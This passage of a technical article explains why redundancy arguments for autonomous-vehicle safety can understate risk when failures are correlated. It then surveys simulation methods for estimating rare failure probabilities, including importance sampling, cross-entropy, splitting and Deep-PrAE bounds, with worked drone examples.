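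Such blunders are rare but common enough to count, since a hundred thousand pairs would include about ten at the rate in the example. The rest of the calculation uses geometry and traffic spacing, so estimating a risk near 10⁻⁸ doesn't require a hundred million hours of observation. *An Aircraft Collision Model* reports that the analysis led to a redesigned system that gave owners and pilots each at least as much as they had first asked for.

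Ocean flight is a favourable case for the model, which assumes that neither pilots nor controllers notice and correct a deviation. That assumption is roughly true far from radar, and it is conservative. Cars, however, continually adjust to each other, and their positions are far from independent.

### How RSS reaches one failure in a billion hours

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours. Such a mistake can be a miss, where the car takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, or a ghost, where it sees a danger that isn't there and may brake hard in front of another vehicle. They calculate that testing the whole system directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

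Instead they propose three subsystems that use different technologies, with the car following the majority. The car therefore misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and the probability that a given pair both miss it is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities, where c is 1 if their misses are independent. There are three possible pairs, so the car's probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same calculation applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp².

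With c equal to 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A simpler case has two subsystems and counts only misses. If each subsystem fails at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and their failures are independent, they fail together at about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without a failure would support the rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for one subsystem. The claim that about 10⁵ hours of data can replace 10⁹ comes from this calculation.

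The data can be recordings from human drivers, because a camera's images depend very little on which policy is driving. Developers can therefore retest the sensing software on the same recordings after each major update.

Weast makes a similar calculation with two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. He calculates that if each channel goes 10⁴ hours between failures, the pair will go 10⁸ hours. He estimates that a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10⁴-hour interval in a few months.

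These products also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Two independent failures in the same hour don't combine to cause harm if each lasts a second and they happen at different moments. Repeating the two-subsystem calculation second by second gives a joint failure rate 3,600 times lower. The hour is therefore a cautious unit for brief independent failures, but the choice of unit doesn't change the rate of failures that affect both subsystems at once.

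### When failures share a cause

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly separate parts. Suppose 1% of each subsystem's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Both then fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times the target. Independent failures still contribute only about 10⁻⁹.

| Share of failures in common | Both fail, per hour | Multiple of the target |
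|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 320 |
| 10% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,200 |
| 25% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,900 |

If even one in 32,000 subsystem failures were shared, the joint failure rate would double. With each subsystem failing at this rate, a test of 10⁵ hours would produce about three failures of each, far too few to show whether 1% are shared, let alone one in 32,000.

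The factor c in the RSS bound allows for some dependence, but if 1% of failures were in common, c would have to be about 320. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small from how the sensors work, but they don't measure it. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are affected by bad weather but not by metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, so the two would seldom make the same kind of error. They add that false lidar detections in fog would make the car slow down, so an unnecessary emergency stop would not be dangerous.

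These are reasonable grounds for expecting different sensors to share fewer failures, but subsystems can fail together even without a common fault. Suppose 1% of hours are foggy, and both subsystems fail 100 times as often in those hours. If their failures are independent within each kind of weather and each subsystem's average failure rate is still 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the joint rate is about 25 times the target, because nearly all the double failures happen in fog.

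Separately written software has shown the same tendency. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million test inputs. Programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Using different kinds of sensors doesn't protect against every fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in outward-looking sensors, treats independence as a reasonable assumption when, for instance, sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps working. But software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, and a calibration error can make the car misplace the objects it detects while each sensor still appears healthy. The classification doesn't include frequencies for these faults, so it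 can't supply the percentage in the table.

### Measurements on neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same images. They use the correlation ρ between two networks' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each network fails with a small probability p, both fail with probability

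ρp + p², approximately.

For rare failures, ρ is therefore close to the share of failures that the two subsystems have in common. By their most favourable estimate, testing perception directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

In the experiments, pairs of small networks classified handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the photographs. Training the two networks on different images lowered it to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs, while changing the network's design made almost no difference.

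Difficult images might explain this, as fog does in the earlier example. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were about them. The correlation fell to around 0.25 in the most uncertain group but was close to 1 in the most confident one. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was usually wrong too, so they were poorly suited to catching each other's mistakes.

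They also trained networks to avoid each other's errors. A strong version of this training brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%. A milder version left the correlation near 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving the networks different views helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At that level, two subsystems still fail together about a quarter as often as either one fails. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that with correlations like those they measured, redundant subsystems could reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten.

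These were toy tasks, and the networks were wrong on roughly 10% to 30% of the images. A car's subsystems would have to fail thousands of times less often, and these experiments can't show how correlated such rare failures would be. Cameras and radar also differ much more than two views of a digit do. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but they are weak evidence of how large the correlation is in a real car.

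Gottschalk and colleagues show that, even if the true correlation is zero, proving that it is low enough in a real car takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means billions of hours. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many proposals for reducing road tests and found that all had substantial gaps and none could replace field testing completely.

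### What designers do about it

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. Separating the two channels avoids the common design in which all the sensors feed a single model of the surroundings, so that losing one sensor can corrupt the whole model. The cars show that each channel can drive without the other's sensors, but both might still fail in the same places. Mobileye's safety page nevertheless calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the probabilities for the two channels, as if their failures were independent.

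BMW's Personal Pilot L3 also checks safety separately for each sensor channel. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the system switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more safety constraints, each of which comes from a single channel. The paper still requires engineers to build every channel to its original integrity level despite the redundancy, whereas Weast uses redundancy to lower the target for each channel from 10⁷ hours between failures to 10⁴.

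Another precaution is to require less of the car after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) examined a sensor layout for a vehicle that drives without human help in limited conditions. The layout met every requirement for the car as a whole but fell short in particular directions in six cases. The worst shortfall was in measuring the relative speed of traffic ahead in urban fog after all the radars had failed. The layout passed once the rules required the car only to bring itself to a safe state, rather than keep driving, after losing all its cameras, all its lidars or all its radars.

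Mobileye has also changed its target. In 2017 the goal was to be a thousand times better than humans, but *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets a target of a time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers, together with the removal of unreasonable risks. Common failures matter less under the new target but can still decide whether a car meets it. If every double miss were fatal, the two subsystems in the table would cause deaths at about a third of the human rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with 1% of failures in common, and at about three times the human rate with 10%.

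## How simulation estimates rare failures

Simulating the complete system avoids having to know how its subsystems' failures are related, because a scenario that defeats two sensors at once counts as a failure if the simulator reproduces it. But failures are as rare in an accurate simulator as on the road, so finding enough of them can take an enormous number of runs.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

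*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for a simulator. Falsification is the search for any scenario in which the system fails. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the most probable failure under the base distribution. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of every failure to get the failure probability p.

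Finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure can give very different answers. Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust from the left has a strength Z above 4, where Z is measured in standard deviations from the average and follows a standard normal distribution. A falsification program might report a crash at Z = 7, although only about one gust in 780 billion is that strong. The most likely failure is a gust just above 4. Neither result gives the probability of a crash, which is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one gust in 31,600. If equally strong gusts from the right also brought the drone down, this probability would double, but the most likely failure would be no more likely than before.

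Bak and Tran's backward search was a form of falsification. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) object in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that falsification often produces exotic scenarios, giving developers little idea of what to fix first. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a bug exists, but a claim about the failure rate requires the total probability of failure.

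### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws scenarios at random from the base distribution and takes the proportion that fail as its estimate of p. Each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of N runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

e = √((1 − p)/(Np)), so N ≈ 1/(pe²) when p is small.

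For the drone, the 100/p runs needed for a 10% error come to about 3.2 million.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many things can vary in a scenario or how complicated the software is. The runs are also independent, so they can be split among thousands of computers. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, 1,000 processors could complete 100 billion ten-second runs in about a year, enough to measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per run to within 10%. But the developer would have to repeat the runs after every change to the software, which would take another year each time.

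### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws its scenarios from a proposal distribution, and the correction for the extra failures takes the form of a weight on each run. Let p₀(x) be the probability density of scenario x under the base distribution and q(x) its density under the proposal. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the integral of I(x)p₀(x), and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

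p = ∫ I(x) p₀(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p₀(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last integral is an average over scenarios drawn from q. With weights w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x), the estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/N) × [I(x₁)w(x₁) + … + I(x_N)w(x_N)].

If a scenario occurs 1,000 times as often under the proposal as in ordinary operation, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. As long as the proposal can produce every scenario in which the system might fail, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals p.

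For the drone, take a proposal that is also a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 but is centred on 4. Dividing the two normal densities gives w(z) = exp(8 − 4z). About half the runs now end in a crash, and each crash counts for at most e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000. The variance of a single weighted run is

e¹⁶ × P(Z > 8) − p² ≈ 4.5p²,

so the relative error after N runs is √(4.5/N), and an error of 10% takes about 450 runs. Plain sampling needs 7,000 times as many.

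The variance formula also shows what the best possible proposal would be. The variance of Iw is zero only if every run gives the same value. Since the average has to be p, that value must be p, which means that I(x)p₀(x)/q(x) = p. Solving for q gives

q*(x) = I(x)p₀(x)/p.

The ideal proposal is the distribution of failures itself, which is the base distribution with all the safe scenarios removed and the rest scaled up so that the probabilities add to 1. Every run would fail, and a single run would give the failure probability p exactly. But nobody can write this proposal down without already knowing p and where all the failures are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

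The proportion of runs that fail is a poor guide to the accuracy of an estimate. If the drone's proposal is centred on 8, more than 99.99% of the runs crash, but reducing the error to 10% still takes about 1.1 million runs. Most of these crashes involve gusts so strong and rare that they contribute almost nothing to p. The estimate depends on the few runs that land just above 4, where most real crashes would happen.

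### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method improves a proposal in rounds. An engineer first chooses a family of distributions, such as all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm then looks for the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, it weights the failures found so far and chooses the distribution that gives them the highest probability. For the normal distributions in this example, the best centre is the weighted average of the failures.

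At the start there may be no failures to average, so the algorithm begins with an easier threshold and tightens it. If it keeps the strongest 10% of gusts in each round, the search goes as follows:

1. It draws gusts from the base distribution. The strongest 10% exceed 1.28, and their average is 1.75.
2. It draws from a normal distribution centred on 1.75. The strongest 10% now exceed 3.04, and their weighted average is 3.32.
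3. It draws from a normal distribution centred on 3.32. The strongest 10% exceed 4.60, which is beyond the real threshold, so the algorithm keeps everything above 4. The weighted average of these crashes is 4.23.
4. It draws a final sample from a normal distribution centred on 4.23 and uses it to calculate p̂.

These figures assume that each round has enough runs to make the averages reliable. The final sample again needs about 450 runs for a 10% error. With 1,000 runs in each of the three search rounds, the total is about 3,450, which is still roughly 900 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

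O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method to a much harder problem, a car driving among five others on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Their scenarios varied the starting position, angle and speed of each vehicle. A neural network trained on recordings of real traffic controlled the other cars, and the scenarios also varied 404 of its parameters. The tested car failed if its time to collision fell below a small threshold. One version of the tested car used lidar, and another also used camera images rendered by the simulator.

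The cross-entropy proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. It did so by boxing in the tested car, making the vehicles behind it about 20% faster, and choosing drivers who changed lanes and braked hard more often. Many of the dangerous events were sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gave lower values for side impacts than for front or rear impacts.

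The gain in precision was smaller. For the lidar version and a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The same number of plain runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and 1.3 million plain runs gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.3 × 10⁻⁵.

This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to search for the proposal. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The researchers used this version to tune their method, and the search for the camera version took only 20,000 runs. Even counting those, the method's standard error for the rarest event they measured in the camera version was less than half of what plain sampling would have achieved with the same total number of runs. For the most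 common of the four events they reported, plain sampling was more precise.

One reason for the modest gain is that the weights become unstable when a proposal changes many quantities at once. The weight of a scenario is a product with one factor for each independent quantity. Suppose the drone's simulator had 500 further inputs that had no effect on whether it crashed, and the proposal shifted each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation. The number of runs needed would rise from 450 to about 82,000, or to about 270 billion if each shift were a fifth of a standard deviation. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept their search within narrow limits, which also stopped the simulated drivers from becoming unrealistic. But the limits kept the proposal close to the base distribution, which restricted how many extra failures it could produce.

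### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids these weights by dividing one rare event into several more common ones. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951, in work on how particles pass through matter. For the drone, one gust in 10 exceeds 1.28. Of those, one in 10 exceeds 2.33, of those one in 10 exceeds 3.09, and of those one in 10 exceeds 3.72. About 32% of the gusts above 3.72 also exceed 4. The probability of a crash is the product of the five proportions:

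0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

The algorithm has to estimate each proportion without waiting for ordinary sampling to produce gusts above 3.72. Norden and colleagues use an adaptive version that chooses the levels as it goes:

- It runs a set of scenarios from the base distribution and ranks them by how dangerous they were.
- It discards a fixed share of the safest ones and records the proportion that remains.
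- It replaces the discarded scenarios with copies of the survivors.
- It makes small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes the scenario back to the safe side of the current level. The rule for accepting the other changes keeps scenarios in the proportions in which they would occur in ordinary traffic.
- It repeats these steps until it reaches the failure threshold, then multiplies the recorded proportions together.

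If the changes made the copies fully independent of one another, estimating the drone's crash probability to within 10% would take about 3,800 runs at each of the five levels, or 19,000 in total. This is far more than the 450 runs the best normal proposal needs, but the engineer doesn't have to guess the shape of the distribution of failures. The number of runs also grows slowly as failures become rarer. Under the same assumption, a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take nine levels and about 73,000 runs, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling. In practice, copies of the same scenario remain partly alike, so the algorithm needs more runs than this. It can also miss kinds of failure that its initial scenarios and random changes don't lead to.

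### A test of OpenPilot

Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. They connected its software to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and treated the system as a black box, observing only how it drove. Each run lasted up to ten seconds on a stretch of motorway with five other vehicles, and both the weather and the other vehicles' behaviour varied. A failure meant a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which included crashes and extremely close calls.

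About one run in 10,000 failed. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, that is one failure in 1,250 miles. As a reference, the researchers also made about 160,000 plain runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at this rate. The reference figure therefore has a standard error of roughly 25%.

For these failures, splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold compared with the same number of plain runs. It was less efficient than plain sampling for events more common than one in 1,000. The researchers then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found, to generate similar scenarios, and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold. Unlike the highway comparison, this one counts the runs used to find the proposal, because the researchers gave plain sampling the same total budget.

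The failures fell into four groups, depending on whether there was direct sun or rain and whether the vehicles were moving at similar or very different speeds. Failures in rain were typically about twice as likely as those in direct sun. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not allow enough for this uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into that car. Testing the vision and planning software separately would have missed the problem, because each behaved reasonably given its inputs.

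One failure in 1,250 miles is OpenPilot's failure rate in simulation, not its crash rate on the road. Drivers have to supervise the system, but the simulation included neither a driver who could take over nor the software that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time and which might have prevented some of the crashes. The comparison between sampling methods is more reliable than the failure rate because every method used the same simulator.

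### Predicting the result without running the simulator

Some simulators are so slow that even a few thousand runs take too long. A surrogate model can replace most of those runs. It is a fast statistical model that uses the results of scenarios already run to predict whether the system would fail in others.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process as a surrogate for the simulation. The Gaussian process predicts the result of an untested scenario from nearby tested ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In each round, the algorithm chooses three new scenarios to simulate. The first comes from an area where the surrogate is very uncertain, which helps to find failures in new places. The second is near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios. The third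 comes from the predicted failure region, with common scenarios more likely to be chosen than rare ones. The algorithm then refits the surrogate with the new results. After the last round, it uses the surrogate to predict the outcome at every point on a fine grid, and estimates the failure probability by adding up the probabilities of the points where it predicts failure.

In a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, using all three rules together gave an average error of 3.6%. Choosing only points near the boundary gave an error of 94%, because the algorithm could use all its runs on one region. On three artificial problems with known answers, 999 runs gave errors of 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. When the researchers chose the runs uniformly at random and fitted the same kind of surrogate, the errors were 26%, 17% and 5%.

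Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, intended for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed, meaning it did not detect the runway, in 571 of 999 runs, and the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³. Plain sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs, with a relative error of around 41%, and would have needed about 17,000 runs to reduce that error to 10%.

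The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown, so the experiment can't show how accurate the estimate is. The surrogate's predictions may be wrong where the algorithm ran few tests, and running the surrogate more often would not correct them. The method also becomes much harder to use with more inputs. The grid for the runway detector had 500 values for each of its two inputs, or 250,000 points. Five inputs at the same resolution would require 31 trillion points. Better sampling can replace the grid, but the surrogate still has to learn a boundary in five dimensions.

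A model that predicts failures can also help when the same scenario sometimes ends safely and sometimes doesn't, because of random sensor noise, for example. Corso and colleagues describe a result by Uesato and colleagues that the ideal proposal is proportional to p₀(x)√r(x), where r(x) is the chance of failure in scenario x. If a system always fails in one scenario and fails 1% of the time in another that is equally common, the second should get a tenth as many runs as the first. The second causes only a hundredth as many failures, but it needs more runs than that ratio suggests because its outcome varies from run to run. Uesato and colleagues estimated r from earlier versions of the system, which were less safe and so produced more failures to learn from. This works to the extent that the final version fails in similar situations.

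### Changing the proposal during a run

The methods so far mostly choose a whole scenario in advance. But many failures build up over time, and whether the next disturbance is dangerous depends on what has already happened. Suppose the drone meets 16 independent gusts in a row, each with a strength drawn from a standard normal distribution, positive from the left and negative from the right. It crashes if the sum of the strengths is above 16 or below −16. The sum has a standard deviation of 4, so each of these two outcomes is as likely as a single gust above 4 in the earlier example, and the probability of a crash is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

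A proposal that adds 1 to the strength of every gust is very good at producing totals above 16, but in practice it would never produce one below −16. The estimate would be about half the true value. A state-dependent proposal solves this by considering the drone's position before it draws each gust. If the drone has drifted right, gusts from the left become more likely, and if it has drifted left, gusts from the right do. When disturbance x would take the system from state s to state s′, the ideal rule is

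q(x given s) = p₀(x given s) × P(failure from s′)/P(failure from s).

Disturbances become more common in proportion to how much they increase the chance of eventual failure. Using this rule exactly would require already knowing the failure probabilities, as with the earlier ideal proposal.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to approximate the rule. The network takes the current state and outputs a normal distribution from which to draw the next disturbance. The algorithm starts with ordinary disturbances, collects runs that fail or come close, and repeatedly adjusts the network to make such runs more likely.

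They compared four methods on a pendulum that a controller keeps upright, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, and an F-16 fighter with a system that prevents it from hitting the ground. They ran ten trials of each method, with 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of a reference value from 10 million plain runs.

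| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The cross-entropy proposal for the pendulum pushed it in only one direction, so it missed the falls to the other side, like the fixed proposal for the drone. For the F-16, the state-dependent proposal delayed the pull-up manoeuvre by adding errors to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to start it. The new method was the most accurate on all four systems, but the reference values are not exact. Ten million plain runs of the pendulum contain only about 200 failures, so the reference has a standard error of about 7%, as large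 as the error in the table.

Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy had already used state-dependent sampling for a camera-based automatic braking system. They replaced the camera and its obstacle detector with a perception error model, a statistical model of the detector's mistakes. The simulator then doesn't need to produce realistic images, and the proposal can make detection errors more common when they are most dangerous. The accuracy of the estimated failure probability depends on how well the error model describes the real detector.

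Shuo Feng and colleagues reported a much larger gain for road traffic in *Nature* in 2023, with a method that made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres near the tested car. Because almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes, they removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, a technique they call dense reinforcement learning. During a test, the surrounding vehicles drive normally until a critical moment, which limits the number of factors in each run's weight. The researchers tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while its software responded to these simulated vehicles.

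The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events on Interstate 80, but it was tested with different cars, traffic and measures of speed than dense reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that dense reinforcement learning is thousands of times better. Plain sampling also needs more simulations as failures become rarer, so the same method can show a much larger gain when the failure probability is lower.

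### Recent work with learned distributions

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, address cases where the distribution of outcomes has an awkward shape, such as two clusters of failures with almost nothing between them. A normal proposal that covers both clusters wastes most of its samples in the gap. The researchers train a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one and back. They then search for a proposal in the simpler space and convert its samples back to the original one.

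They tested this on a small wheeled robot, a racing car drifting around a corner and an F-16 recovering from a dive, with failure probabilities between 0.4% and 0.7%. The ordinary cross-entropy method underestimated these probabilities by 92%, 96% and 100%, respectively. In the simpler space, it overestimated the robot's by 46% and underestimated the car's by 4% and the F-16's by 61%. This is a clear improvement, but only the car's estimate is accurate enough to be of much use.

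Training the flows took 100,000 simulated runs for the robot, 500,000 for the car and a million for the F-16. The F-16 runs would contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would give the failure probability to within about 1.5%. Kruse and colleagues argue that a developer could reuse the flow after changing the definition of failure. This could save time if the new failures were too rare to count in the original runs, but then the flow's training data would also contain very few of them. The experiments don't show how accurate the flow would be for such rare failures.

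## Why a simulated estimate can be too low

Importance sampling and splitting can both give a failure probability that is far too low, even if the simulator's physics is perfect. The sampler may never reach one kind of failure, or the base distribution may make dangerous scenarios rarer than they are on the road.

### A failure the sampler never reaches

Suppose a drone can crash in two ways. Mode A, a hard gust during landing, has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight. Mode B, a lost positioning signal between tall buildings, has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The engineer knows only about A and chooses a proposal under which half the runs end in A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Under the same proposal, only one run in a million ends in B.

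The chance that none of the 10,000 runs includes B is 0.999999 to the power 10,000, or 99%. In that case, the engineer gets an estimate of about 1.00 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95% interval from 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.02 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is 11 × 10⁻⁵, 11 times the estimate.

The usual error estimate does not reveal the underestimate because it depends only on the variation among the runs that took place. The true standard error is 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times the reported one. A run ending in B would have a weight of 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁶ = 100, five million times the weight of a run ending in A. If one of the 10,000 runs ended in B, the estimate would be 0.01, about 90 times too high. Over many repetitions, these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the method is still unbiased, but a developer usually does the experiment only once.

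Plain sampling would have been safer. Ten thousand plain runs would have a 67% chance of including at least one crash. If they included none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the true value. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 900,000 plain runs, compared with 83 million runs sampled from the engineer's proposal.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that the same thing can happen when a normal variable causes failures at both extremes and the proposal covers only one, like the one-sided proposal for the drone in 16 gusts. The estimate settles near the probability of failures on that side, and the reported error stays small. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, add that the results look the same as they would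 for a smaller set of failures.

The 2020 paper also tested standard methods on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and a known failure probability. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, while reporting a relative error below 5% in most settings. With two normal distributions it did well. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low, even though it doesn't use a proposal distribution that could be in the wrong place. The problem was extreme, with a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ in one setting, so these percentages may not apply to more ordinary tests.

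A safer proposal mixes several normal distributions, each centred on the most likely failure in one region, called a dominating point. The centres don't have to be exact. *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) considers a single convex failure region and a proposal centred d standard deviations from its dominating point. The paper's bound on the mean squared result of a run, which also limits the variance, grows by a factor of exp(d²). That factor is 2.7 for one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three.

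Missing a region is sometimes harmless. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which the missed dominating points are so rare that leaving them out doesn't affect the method's efficiency. If mode B had a probability of 10⁻⁸, ignoring it would lower the drone's estimate by only 0.1%. But an engineer who doesn't know that B exists can't tell whether it is rare enough to ignore.

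### Reporting an upper bound instead

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) deals with missed failures by estimating the probability of a set larger than the set of failures. It assumes that making a scenario more extreme in every respect never makes it safer (orthogonal monotonicity). Suppose a car stops in time when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the road has 20% less grip than usual. Under this assumption, it would also stop in time at 5 m/s² with 10% less grip, and in every other case that is milder on both counts. Each safe run therefore implies that a rectangle of scenarios is safe. Deep-PrAE counts all scenarios outside these rectangles as failures, including untested ones, so the set contains every real failure.

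The edge of this set is a staircase that can have thousands of corners, and each corner would need its own normal distribution in the proposal. The researchers therefore train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then make its threshold stricter until every scenario it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. An optimisation program finds the dominating points of the network's failure region, and importance sampling estimates the probability of that region. This last stage uses only the network, so it needs no further simulation.

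On the two-dimensional problem, the upper bounds always exceeded the true value, even though the first batch of runs came from the cross-entropy proposal that had missed one of the two regions. The network's bounds were up to 100 times tighter than those from the rectangles alone.

The researchers also simulated an automated car following a human-driven one for 60 seconds, with a random change in the leader's acceleration every four seconds. In one setting, the network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. To check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, they estimated the bound to within roughly 1% with about 1,000 runs taking 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. But plain sampling found no crashes in this test, so nobody knows the true rate or how far above it the bound lies. They describe the driving problem as only close to monotonic, so the guarantee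 doesn't strictly apply.

Traffic often breaks the assumption. A pedestrian who runs across the road may leave the lane before a car arrives, while one who walks is still in front of it. If higher pedestrian speed counted as more extreme, a safe simulation with a runner would mean wrongly counting all slower pedestrians as safe, and the "upper bound" on the failure probability could be too low.

A guaranteed bound can also be too loose to be useful. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues wanted to rank traffic-sign classifiers with nearly equal error rates, so they needed estimates of the rates, not just bounds on them. Their variant, Deep IS, uses the same kind of network to choose where to sample but checks each sample with the real classifier. They tested both methods on small traffic-sign images with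 random noise added. The table shows how many samples each method needed for a relative error of 10% and how its result compared with that of plain sampling.

| Method | Samples, stronger noise | Result ÷ plain estimate | Samples, weaker noise | Result ÷ plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 44,000 | 0.91 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 21,000 | 10.0 | 118,000 | 14.3 |

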